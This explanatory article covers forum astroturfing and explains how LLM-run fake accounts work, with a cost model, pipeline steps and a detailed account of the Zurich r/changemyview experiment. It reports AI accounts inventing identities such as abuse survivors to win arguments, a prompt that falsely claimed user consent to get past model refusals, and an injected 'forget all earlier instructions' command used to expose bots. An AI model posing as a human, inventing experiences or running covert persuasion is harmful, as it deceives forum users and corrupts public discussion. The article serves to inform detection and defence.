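# Astroturfing and bot campaigns on online forums: how accounts run by language models work alongside human agitators

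## Astroturfing on forums before language models

Astroturfing is the practice of hiding who is behind a message so that it looks like the unprompted view of ordinary people. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and dates to 1985, when US senator Lloyd Bentsen received a large volume of cards and letters promoting the insurance industry's interests and remarked that a Texan could tell such mail from real grass roots. On online forums such as Reddit and Hacker News, astroturfers direct accounts that pose as independent members. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some of these accounts have posted text written by a language model (LLM), an AI system that writes in response to instructions, while people may write every word posted by other accounts in the same campaign. Leaked emails, a criminal trial and several platform investigations show how campaigns divided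 the work between people and software well before ChatGPT.

Suppose a headphone maker wants hobbyists to believe that its new model is a favourite. An employee opens ten accounts on an audio forum, gives each a persona (an invented biography, opinions and writing style), and has them recommend the headphones to one another. Each account is a sockpuppet, a false identity presented as independent of the person behind it. Together the ten form a campaign, a set of accounts that someone secretly steers towards one aim. The employee is the operator, the person who runs campaign accounts or supervises the software that does. An agitator posts in their own words to start, steer or inflame a discussion for the campaign, for example by picking a fight with owners of a rival brand. The same person can be both operator and agitator. A bot is an account whose posts or votes come from software, and a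 hybrid account is one that software and a person run between them.

An account run by software is not necessarily deceptive. Many Reddit communities use bots to remove posts or greet newcomers. Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection* describes WikiTextBot, which was clearly a bot and answered any post containing a Wikipedia link with a summary of the page.

Astroturfing also differs from open campaigning, brigading and spam, which forum members often confuse with it. A company that posts under its own name, or a party that asks its supporters to comment, is campaigning openly. Brigading happens when members of one community descend on another to vote or argue. It may break the rules, but the participants are real people who usually mean what they write. Ordinary spam promotes a link or a product, often by software and often to raise a site in search results, and it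 can work even if no reader mistakes the sender for a fellow member. These practices can overlap with astroturfing, since an operator can set off a brigade of sincere people who don't know that anyone is steering them.

### The parts of a forum

On a forum, someone starts a thread by posting a link, a question or an opinion, and others reply beneath it. Reddit divides its threads among thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject and rules. Most members use pseudonyms, which protect people who want to discuss an illness or an employer but leave readers with little besides an account's past posts to judge it by.

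Members vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes help decide what other people see first. Each account also has a score, called karma, based on other members' votes. Readers take high karma as a sign of good standing, and some communities refuse posts from accounts that are very new or have too little karma. Upvotes therefore help a campaign's comments get seen and help its accounts gain trust and post in more communities.

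Volunteer moderators do most of the daily policing on Reddit. They write their subreddit's rules, remove posts and ban people from that subreddit. Reddit's staff can remove an account from the whole site, and they can see technical records that moderators cannot, such as the network addresses used to log in. A moderator who suspects that one person runs five accounts usually has to judge from the accounts' public posts.

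### Commenters on wages

In July 2009 somebody opened a thread in a World of Warcraft community on the Chinese forum service Baidu, with no text and only a title telling Junpeng Jia that his mother wanted him home for dinner. Within two days the thread had some 300,000 replies and more than 7 million clicks. A Beijing public relations firm later claimed that it had staged the thread to keep the community active while the game was down for maintenance. It said it had used more than 800 paid posters with nearly 20,000 user IDs, or about 25 each. The firm had reason to exaggerate because it sold publicity, but the arrangement fits what Chen, Wu and colleagues (2011) describe in *Battling the Internet Water Army*. ("Water army" is the Chinese name for paid posters who flood a site.) For the study, Cheng Chen signed up with a website that recruited posters and took on its assignments.

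A trainer team working under a project manager planned where and when to post and handed out shared user IDs. A resources team collected or created those IDs and had good writers prepare templates. The posters, often students or unemployed people, earned 30 or 50 cents for each post that passed a check, but nothing if the target site deleted it. Another team kept on good terms with the sites' webmasters so that the posts stayed up.

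The pay scheme also made the posters easier to detect. Chen and colleagues studied comments on the news site Sina about a 2010 quarrel between two Chinese software companies, 360 and Tencent, and identified 70 of 552 commenters as probable paid posters. Half of the suspects left less than two and a half minutes between comments on average, compared with 23% of the others. Copying distinguished the groups far better. Of the 70 suspects, 55 had at least six pairs of nearly identical comments, compared with only about 4% of the others. A classifier trained on these habits then found 60 of 82 suspects on a different site, Sohu, and wrongly flagged 3 of 141 other users. When it did not compare the texts of comments, it found 32 suspects and wrongly flagged 33 other users. No poster had confessed, so the researchers labelled the suspects by reading their comments, and the classifier's score measures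 agreement with that judgement.

Evidence about the Chinese state's commenters is firmer because it comes from their own correspondence. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. Workers had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them. King, Pan and Roberts recovered 43,757 posts from these emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). Some were on forums such as Baidu's, but many more were on government websites and the microblog Weibo. More than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, accounted for 99.3% of the posts. The researchers found no sign of payment per post, although it was popularly believed that ordinary citizens wrote such posts for 50 cents each. They also looked for bots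 and concluded that a person had written each post. Extrapolating from the district to the whole country, they estimated 448 million such posts a year.

The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district office sent round three popular posts about the region at 5:30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of posts of its own on economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, and hardly any argued with anyone. Chinese internet users expected government commenters to be more combative. When King and colleagues sampled posts whose authors other users had accused of being government commenters, 65% consisted of argument or of taunts at foreign countries. The few accused people whom the researchers could identify included a comedian and a marketing executive, and none was likely to be a state commenter.

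Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, used both human writers and bots. Its employees posed as Americans around the 2016 US presidential election, and the company also ran automated Twitter accounts to amplify existing posts, according to the special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report. The operators were sloppy, and investigators could trace them to a single building, as Packet Storm's *Super secretive Russian disinfo operation discovered dating back to 2014* recounts.

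### A program that voted

The clearest early case of people and software working together on astroturfing comes from South Korea, where many people read the news on Naver, the country's dominant web portal. At the time, Naver put the comments with the most "agree" clicks at the top of the comment section. In The Korea Herald's *Inside 'Druking' scandal* (2018), Lee Eun-joo, a communication professor at Seoul National University, observed that many people think they know the popular opinion after reading two or three comments. Anyone who could choose those comments could therefore influence what readers took to be public opinion without writing thousands of comments.

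Kim Dong-won, a political blogger who wrote as Druking, led a group of followers that set out to manipulate online comments for the Democratic Party and its presidential candidate, Moon Jae-in. The group built a program called King Crab, which automatically clicked on chosen comments. Baek reports in *A Fateful Week of 'Comment Manipulation'* that prosecutors counted more than 88.4 million clicks on 1.188 million comments between December 2016 and April 2018. That is about 74 clicks per comment, across some 76,000 articles on three portals. Recorded manipulations using the program rose from 1,154 in December 2016 to 7.48 million by May 2017, the month of the election, according to Kim (2018), in *Druking's opinion rigging ultimately designed to sway 2017 presidential vote*.

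People wrote comments and decided which ones King Crab would promote, and some members also pressed the like and dislike buttons themselves. Asia Economy's *7 Key Members of Gyeonggomo Involved in 'Druking Manipulation' Fined* reports that members supplied phone SIM chips registered to themselves and their families, which let the group switch between accounts. The accounts were therefore linked to real names. Police counted 2,290 IDs and about 2.1 million clicks for just two days in January 2018, the South China Morning Post reported.

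By then the group had turned on the government it had helped, allegedly because the president's office had refused its requests. Korea JoongAng Daily's *More manipulation by ‘Druking’* reports that the group used 614 IDs to push up two comments critical of the government under an article about a joint women's ice hockey team with North Korea. After a public petition demanded an investigation and the ruling party's leader attacked Naver for neglecting fake news, Naver went to the police, who found that the party's own supporters were responsible. Cho's *The Druking Comment Manipulation Case... Investigation Triggered by Inter-Korean Unified Team Issue* relates that South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence for Druking in 2020 and, in 2021, a two-year sentence for Kim Kyung-soo, a provincial governor and ally of the president, as an accomplice. Kim's side maintained that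 Druking had acted alone.

A news portal differs from a forum in that its commenters rarely know one another and it has no volunteer moderators to notice a stranger. But Reddit and Hacker News share the feature that King Crab exploited, a display order that depends on members' clicks.

### One post and gone

Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation dating back to 2014, posted directly on forums. Its operators published about 2,500 pieces in seven languages on more than 300 platforms, according to an investigation by the network analysis company Graphika, reported by Courthouse News. They relied on forged documents and fake accounts on Reddit, the blogging site Medium and smaller forums. DFRLab's *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019) found far more of their activity on these sites than on Facebook or Twitter. Typically an operator opened an account, planted one story and abandoned the account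 within the hour, with little visible use of software to automate the work.

Throwaway accounts helped hide the operators, whom Graphika's investigators could not identify. But the operators repeated the same routine, so after Facebook found a small cluster of the accounts in May 2019, researchers could look for the same habits elsewhere. In October 2019 a Reddit account posted leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States. Reddit found that the account shared a pattern with those already exposed and that a small group of accounts was manipulating votes on the post, according to the company's statement in Boing Boing (2019). That December, Reddit banned 61 accounts and one subreddit. *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, 2019) reports that twelve of the accounts had helped spread the leak. The operators' writing also contained errors typical of native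 Russian speakers, as Euromaidan Press' *Secondary Infektion* (2020) notes, though the errors alone could not establish who was responsible.

### Repetition without a bot

Copying and haste exposed several of these campaigns, but an account that posts the same thing repeatedly is not necessarily a bot. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, examined a case in which people mistook such accounts for bots. In 2020 and 2021, many Reddit accounts with similar names replied to people with a single mushroom emoji. Other users called it a bot invasion and founded a subreddit to stop it.

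Graham and Carlon collected 9,728 comments and identified 155 accounts, partly from the ban lists of volunteer bot hunters. Of these accounts, 83.2% posted the mushroom ten times or fewer, and 8.4% posted it more than 20 times. Graham and Carlon concluded that the invasion was largely people imitating one another for fun. The subreddit devoted to opposing the mushrooms received the most of them, and its members often upvoted them.

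Graham and Carlon call the behaviour "botting", a term that Schäfer (2025), in *Call the (Bot-)Police*, applies to repetitive posting and messaging on Instagram meant to provoke a response. For Graham and Carlon, botting may be manual, semi-automated or fully automated, and the posts can look the same in all three cases. The mushroom accounts also had no hidden sponsor, so they were not good examples of either bots or astroturfing. Repeating one emoji is an extreme case, and a joke that spreads by imitation is little guide to how often repeated political or commercial messages come from real members. But the case shows that repetition is poor evidence of software, and that accounts on a ban list for bots may be run by people.

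### What held the old campaigns back

Hired posters or officials on working time had to produce each comment, so twice as many comments took roughly twice as much labour. Templates and copying saved some of that labour but left the same sentences all over a site. The water army's managers knew this and forbade copying from other users, but they paid by the post, and many posters copied anyway.

Conversation took even more labour. To answer a stranger convincingly, someone has to read the thread, remember what the persona claimed last month and write like a native speaker. Cheap labour did not provide this. Of the 70 suspects whom Chen and colleagues identified on Sina, 59 wrote replies no more than half the time, compared with about a quarter of other users. Secondary Infektion's operators avoided maintaining personas by discarding each account, which left them without the history or karma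 to make a story more credible. Software could multiply clicks, as King Crab did, or repeat a fixed text, but it could not sustain an argument with another user.

Language models weakened all of these limits at once. Graham (2025) writes in *Bots and Moral Panic* that they have abruptly cut the cost of bots that converse fluently and produce original text. The paper discusses a network of ChatGPT-generated accounts that the marine scientist Terry Hughes found posting about the Great Barrier Reef. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise says AI tools have made covert campaigns easier and cheaper to create, though many still produce repetitive posts and favor quantity over quality.

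## What a fake account costs

Cheap text does not by itself make a campaign cheap. An operator also has to obtain accounts, make them look established, check what they post, perhaps buy votes for them, and replace the ones that moderators or the platform ban. Most of these expenses fit into one formula:

cost per surviving comment = (A/n + g + h) / s

An account that is ready to post costs A and makes n comments before it is banned, so each comment's share of the account's price is A/n. The operator also pays a generation cost, g, for a language model to write each comment, and h per comment for human labour. The share of comments that stay up is s, and dividing by s spreads the cost of removed comments over those that readers can still see.

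Suppose an account costs $5 and makes 50 comments before a ban, and four in five of those comments stay up. The account then adds 10 cents to the cost of each comment. If a person writes each comment for 40 cents, the total is 50 cents, or about $0.63 per surviving comment. If a model writes it for 0.2 cents and a person spends 5 cents' worth of time checking it, each surviving comment costs $0.19. The model cuts the cost of writing the text by more than 99%, but the cost of a surviving comment falls by only about 70%. The account's share of that cost rises from a fifth to two-thirds.

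Those inputs are invented. Market prices can replace most of them.

### Buying an account

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they let someone open an account. Vendors get around this check by receiving the codes on SIM farms, which are banks of phone cards, and selling them to people who want to register. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, a code cost on average $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

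Verification codes often fail, which raises the real price of an account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large provider worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. If a buyer also pays for failed codes, each account verified through the first provider costs nearly five times the list price of a code. Much of the difference between the providers came from the kind of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap to buy by the thousand, but many platforms now recognise and block them, whereas a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's.

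The index covers few sites that resemble a hobby board, and a forum that asks only for an email address doesn't impose this cost. One pattern in the data probably applies to forums too. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs local ones. A Reddit profile shows no phone number, so a campaign aimed at one country can register its accounts wherever codes are cheapest.

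Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists the price of a new Reddit account as $0.09 on 2 November 2026. Novaknown is a minor news site and took its figures from sellers' pages. These figures are asking prices, with no guarantee that an account will last.

### Age, karma and votes

A new account is cheap partly because it can do little in communities that require a minimum account age or karma. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined listings on underground markets, mainly for sites such as TikTok, X and YouTube, and found that sellers emphasised follower counts, likes, views, account age and existing content. Age and karma play a similar part on Reddit. 404 Media reported in 2024 that companies were combining AI text with bought Reddit accounts to rank high on Google.

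Novaknown found an account registered in 2022 for sale at $0.56, six times the price of a new one. A single post from an account at least two months old with at least 500 karma cost $15. The seller of the post presumably charges for the risk of losing the account, but the price gap still suggests that good standing costs far more than age alone.

An operator can build a history instead of buying one. At the 2026 text prices given below, a model can write 100 harmless comments for about 3 cents, so language models may lower A as well as g. But they cannot make an account older, so the operator has to maintain each account for months and will lose some before they post anything for the campaign.

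Upvotes cost about $0.02 each in Novaknown's list. A vote seller who paid 56 cents for an old account would need 28 votes from it to recover the price, so this trade also depends on accounts surviving. Vote selling is an old trade. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) studied a website where people do small tasks for pay and counted 77,104 purchased Reddit upvotes. Buyers could rarely get more than some tens of thousands of likes or votes, far fewer than the millions that celebrities and major political topics attract. But a couple of hundred upvotes can have a large effect in a specialised subreddit, and 200 cost $4 at the 2026 price.

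### Writing and checking

Estimates of the cost of hand-written propaganda rely on a little evidence about Russian operations. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used job advertisements and press reports that implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Sampling at random from these ranges gave a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 per post, averaging $0.44.

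Software was already far cheaper than that in 2023. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, could write a 40-token post for about a quarter of a cent. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for a small model, GPT-6 Luna, so writing the same post cost 120 times less. A convincing forum reply takes more than 40 tokens, because the model has to read the thread first. Reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 costs about $0.0003 with Luna and $0.03 with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model.

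Much of the fall is very recent. Luna's predecessor came out in June 2026 at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). At those prices the same reply would have cost about $0.0032, more than ten times as much as in September. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of passing for a regular on an audio forum.

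Labour is harder to remove. Musser expected most campaigns to have a person read the model's drafts and approve or lightly edit them. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster that person can produce and review drafts with a model, p the share of drafts that are usable, and IC the model's charge per draft. The model saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

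Using a language model saves money when a usable draft, including the time spent on rejected ones, costs less than a post written by hand. Because generating a draft costs so little, the condition is roughly α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing and p is the share of drafts that are usable. If reviewing is four times faster, the model saves money once more than one draft in four is usable. In Musser's simulations, the average break-even point was also 25%, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If three drafts in four were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

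The break-even point depends mostly on α, one of the least certain inputs. Musser let it vary from 2 to 10, a range based on studies of programmers who used AI to complete code. Someone who has to reread a thread and a persona's old comments before approving a reply may save less time than a programmer does. The $3 million also covers only the text. Musser assumed that the propagandist already had accounts, and noted in a footnote that maintaining a large stock of them "is often more costly than content production".

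### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have helped push prices down. According to Woolf, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model released in April 2026, cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, so a forum reply from it cost about the same as one from Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. But once a reply costs a small fraction of a cent, further price cuts hardly affect a campaign's budget.

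Open weights matter more for supervision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for customers who are generating propaganda and close their accounts. It can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machine. To estimate how much protection is lost, Musser assumed that each detection would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, at an average cost of $6.84, before the operator could resume work.

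If three-quarters of the hosted model's drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the company hosting the model would have to detect misuse in about 4% of drafts to wipe out the operator's saving. If an open model performs 90% as well, the operator will switch to it once detection reaches about 0.2%. Monitoring can then add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents a post, provided that both models produce usable text more than half the time.

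The assumption that an open model can perform nearly as well as the most advanced models has become more plausible since 2023. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, and few forum comments require one that advanced.

Operators don't always choose the option that looks cheapest. Musser pointed to networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's stock refusal messages, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored service and not reading its output. Small campaigns also have less reason to customise a model. In one of Musser's scenarios, spending $600 to adapt an open model paid off only after roughly 130,000 posts, whereas the Secondary Infektion campaign published about 2,500 pieces in all.

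### The sum at 2026 prices

These prices replace some of the invented numbers in the formula. A is $0.56, the price of the Reddit account from 2022. A hand-written comment costs $0.44, Musser's average. For a generated comment, the calculation assumes that producing and reviewing a draft is six times faster than writing one, which is the midpoint of Musser's range, and that three drafts in four are usable. Checking then costs about $0.10 per posted comment, and Luna's charge is about $0.0004. Operators do not publish how long their accounts last, so n and s remain assumptions. The table keeps s at 0.8 and varies n.

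| Cost per surviving comment | Ban after 50 comments | Ban after 5 | Ban after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | $0.56 | $0.69 | $1.25 |
| Generated and checked | $0.14 | $0.26 | $0.82 |
| Generated, unchecked | $0.01 | $0.14 | $0.70 |

With long-lived accounts, a model cuts the cost by about three-quarters even when a person checks every comment. The checker's time accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost, so wages matter much more than model prices. Even if the text were free, the cost would drop only from 13.7 to 13.6 cents. For an employee who earns $20 an hour and could write 15 comments an hour, a hand-written comment costs $1.33 in labour, and a model-written one that the employee checks costs about 30 cents.

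Unchecked comments are much cheaper still, at 1.4 cents each, and the account makes up 97% of that cost. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect software to run thousands of personas with little human oversight, so that labour would no longer limit campaigns as it used to. Musser thought unchecked automation was already workable in 2023 for campaigns meant only to distract, since the quality of each post hardly matters in them. On a forum, though, a single stock refusal from the model, posted as a comment, can give an account away. If skipping the check means an account lasts 5 comments instead of 50, the cost per comment rises to 14 cents, which cancels the saving.

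Some fake comments were already cheap when people wrote them or software copied them. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 comments on a typical social media post, or about 5 cents each. That is well below Musser's average for a hand-written post and below the table's figure for a checked one. For buyers who were satisfied with such comments, the main advantage of a language model is better text rather than a lower price.

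Votes can cost more than everything else combined. Twenty upvotes at 2 cents each add 40 cents to a checked comment that costs 14 cents, so they make up about three-quarters of the total.

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called the cost of getting past phone checks "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. That is plainly right for a single US or British account. Yet the Cambridge team also argues that SIM card regulation could discourage manipulation. Both can be true because an account's price is spread over the comments it makes (the term A/n). If more expensive SIM cards or an identity check raise the price of an account by $5, each surviving comment costs about 13 cents more when the account makes 50 comments, and $1.25 more when moderators ban it after five.

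Fast bans have little effect when replacements are cheap. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Novaknown, but at 9 cents each, replacing them all would cost their owners about $9,000 in total. Schroeder and colleagues argue that defences should aim to raise attackers' costs, because no defence will stop every campaign. By that standard, a forum gains most from banning accounts that were expensive or took months to build.

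## How a language model runs a forum account

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and returns text. It can't remember earlier prompts or act on the forum itself, so ordinary software logs in, stores the persona and the account's history, checks for replies, fetches threads, assembles each prompt and posts the result. To produce one comment, the software may call the model several times, first to judge whether a thread suits the account, then to guess what sort of person started it, then to write and rank possible replies.

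The best-documented forum accounts run by language models were part of an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit with nearly 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view shifts, even partly, awards the commenter a mark called a delta. The accounts posted about 1,500 comments written by language models, and nobody on the forum knew. The researchers have stayed anonymous and dropped their plan to publish, but their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the system step by step.

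### Persona and memory

Suppose the headphone maker uses software to run one of its fake accounts. The persona might be a page of notes about a retired sound engineer who owns two older pairs and distrusts anything wireless. The software puts this page at the top of every prompt, and the model writes in character. The prompt must also include the account's earlier comments if the model is to stay consistent with them, so the software needs to keep a log. Including the whole log makes each prompt longer and more expensive. If the software includes only part of it, the model may contradict an earlier comment, for example by mentioning the engineer's daughter in March and saying in June that he has no children. On Reddit, anyone who can open the account's profile can compare the two comments.

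Operators of real campaigns plan their personas with some care. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group that planned to use believable "daily life" personas on Facebook, which would first build an identity by posting about lifestyle, work and current affairs. Other operators invented personas of immigrants living in the United States, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*.

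The Zurich system was cruder in this respect, because its published design has no step for looking up what an account had said before. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes the planned instructions, which forbade lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Nothing in the design prevented an account from claiming a different background in each thread.

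Even a single comment could be inconsistent. Willison reproduces one whose supposed author, a centrist, describes his wife's family to make a point about immigration. He writes that her parents immigrated from El Salvador, then a few lines later that her mother was born in the United States, just inside the border. Both could be true, but the comment doesn't explain how. A researcher had approved it, since the team checked every comment before posting it, but they were checking for harm, and this kind of inconsistency is easy to miss.

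### Choosing a thread and reading its author

Next, the software sends each new thread to a model, which decides whether the account should reply. A commercial campaign would look for threads about its product or a rival's. The Zurich system used a model to select posts that could be answered using only what was known before 2024, because the training data of at least one of its models ended in December 2023. This filter kept the accounts out of discussions where not knowing recent news would reveal that they were automated, so the experiment mostly tested arguments that don't depend on recent events.

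The software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the model received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, a separate model first used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to predict their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and the writing model received these predictions along with the post. The "community aligned" condition used a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

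Profiling works badly on new accounts because there is little to read. The guesses can also be wrong, and the draft doesn't report how often they were right. A wrong guess can be worse than none if the reply addresses a young woman as a middle-aged man.

Reading the thread creates another risk, because its text goes into the same prompt as the operator's instructions, and the model can follow commands in the thread as if they came from the operator. A suspicious member can reply with a command to forget all earlier instructions and write a poem about soup. If the account posts the poem, it is exposed as automated and is no longer useful to the operator. The same trick may make the model reveal parts of its instructions.

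### Drafting and selection

The prompt for a draft contains the persona, the thread, anything known about the thread's author, and the operator's instructions. The output is sometimes unusable because the model refuses or introduces the comment with a line such as "Here is a reply in the voice of a retired engineer". Software that doesn't check for such text posts it. Posted refusals exposed some of the Twitter networks that Musser described.

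To make refusals less likely, the Zurich researchers told their models that the forum's users had given informed consent, although none had. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, quote a prompt that cites this supposed consent as a reason to "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". A hosted model usually cannot check such a claim from inside a conversation, which limits the protection its refusals offer.

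For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. In the generic and personalised conditions, they came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all among the leading models of 2024. Another model then compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. The 15 comparisons this takes are cheap at today's prices, and they let an operator discard weak drafts without reading them.

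The judging model may well prefer a moving story about a wife's family to an accurate but dry argument, and it has no way to check whether the wife exists. Selecting for a natural style can also change what a reply says. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had models write 20 candidate replies to real social media posts and picked the one that a classifier was least able to tell from human writing. These replies were further in meaning from what the real user had written. An operator who wants a particular message in a convincing voice may have to compromise on one to get the other.

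### Posting and answering back

An account that replies within seconds, at any hour, looks automated. The Zurich system waited at least 10 minutes before replying, and usually about 15. Its accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a subreddit that received about 7,000 a day.

Ho reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that, according to the researchers, Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from other users but still lets the account read and post. The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators exposed them. The archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, an average of 46 each. The average combines accounts that Reddit caught early with accounts that it never caught on its own, and readers probably never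 saw some of the comments.

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI account that commented on YouTube and whose profile openly described it as an AI agent. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably because they included links or a statement that they came from a bot. One user replied to a later comment with "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis, and didn't engage further.

A reply like that starts the cycle again. The software gives the model the new comment, the thread so far and the persona, and the model has to answer, concede or stay silent. A fake member has the most chances to slip up in these exchanges. The Zurich experiment barely tested them, because its accounts made one good opening argument and almost never came back to defend it. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 could have been follow-ups in the same thread.

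### How often the Zurich accounts changed a view

The draft reports results for 478 posts.

| Author of the reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models, generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model, community aligned | The post, after training on comments that earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
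| Human members | | 3% | 2–3% |

Replies from the first two conditions earned deltas about six times as often as human replies. The personalised replies did better than 99% of individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 comment karma, and the researchers wrote that no user had ever said they suspected AI was writing the comments.

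The intervals for personalised and generic replies almost coincide, so profiling made no measurable difference. Users would not have protected themselves much by hiding their posting history. Training on the community's own successful comments seems to have made the replies worse. But the community-aligned replies all came from a version of GPT-4o, while the others were chosen as the best among drafts from three different models, so the choice of model may account for some of the gap.

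The figure for human commenters counts only direct replies to the poster, which the subreddit's rules require to challenge the view. It also counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion under such a reply. Both choices are fair to the human commenters, since replies deeper in a thread often agree with the poster or address somebody else. The researchers say their results held after they accounted for how soon each comment appeared, so speed doesn't explain the gap either.

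The missing posts are a bigger problem. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left fewer than half. If people who dislike the replies tend to delete their posts, the delta rate among the remaining posts will be too high. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta and each condition had lost the same share of posts, the rate for personalised replies would fall from 18% to about 8%. The human rate would need the same correction, so the models' rate might still be much higher, but the sixfold ratio depends on how deletions affected the model and human rates.

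Alpert and Adams add that the study did not control for bots and trolls among the forum's own users, so some of the deltas may have come from other language models. The models also had an advantage unrelated to their writing, because they were allowed to invent life stories. Willison pointed out that the study might show only that commenters who do this win more arguments than those who stick to the truth, whether they are people or machines. A fair test would have either let a group of human commenters lie too or barred the models from lying.

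A delta is also easy to give on a forum whose members come to hear the other side, and it doesn't show whether the new view lasts even a week. Experiments elsewhere have produced different results on how persuasive AI is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more persuasive than championship debaters in conversation, while *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot's covert arguments barely changed its users' views.

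### Invented experience

The comments that the moderators released show how much the Zurich accounts relied on made-up lives. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label all 1,532. In 42.9% of them, the supposed author adopted an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or the status of a survivor. In 64.7%, the supposed author claimed authority from personal experience. The second figure is larger because someone can write "I've seen this happen at work" without saying who they are. Formal credentials appeared in only 3.9%.

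Nearly three-quarters of the comments also appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 93.3% contained some disagreement or correction. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that human members write differently. In earlier studies of the same subreddit, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The comparison is loose because it doesn't use human comments from the same threads. Some of the disagreement also comes from the forum's rule that direct replies must challenge the poster.

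The labels are probably accurate enough to show overall patterns. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. But the archive doesn't record which model wrote a comment or which condition it belonged to, so nobody outside the team can check whether the comments with invented experiences were the ones that won deltas, which Willison's objection depends on.

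Half of all the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, a pattern that can be found without labelling them. People arguing on a forum write anything from one line to an essay, so this narrow range is a sign of a uniform style, though a reader would have to compare dozens of comments to notice it.

### Disclosure and reactions

The researchers wrote to the subreddit's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told their members on 26 April. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected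 that the ethics commission had considered "values based arguments" and that the researchers had then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

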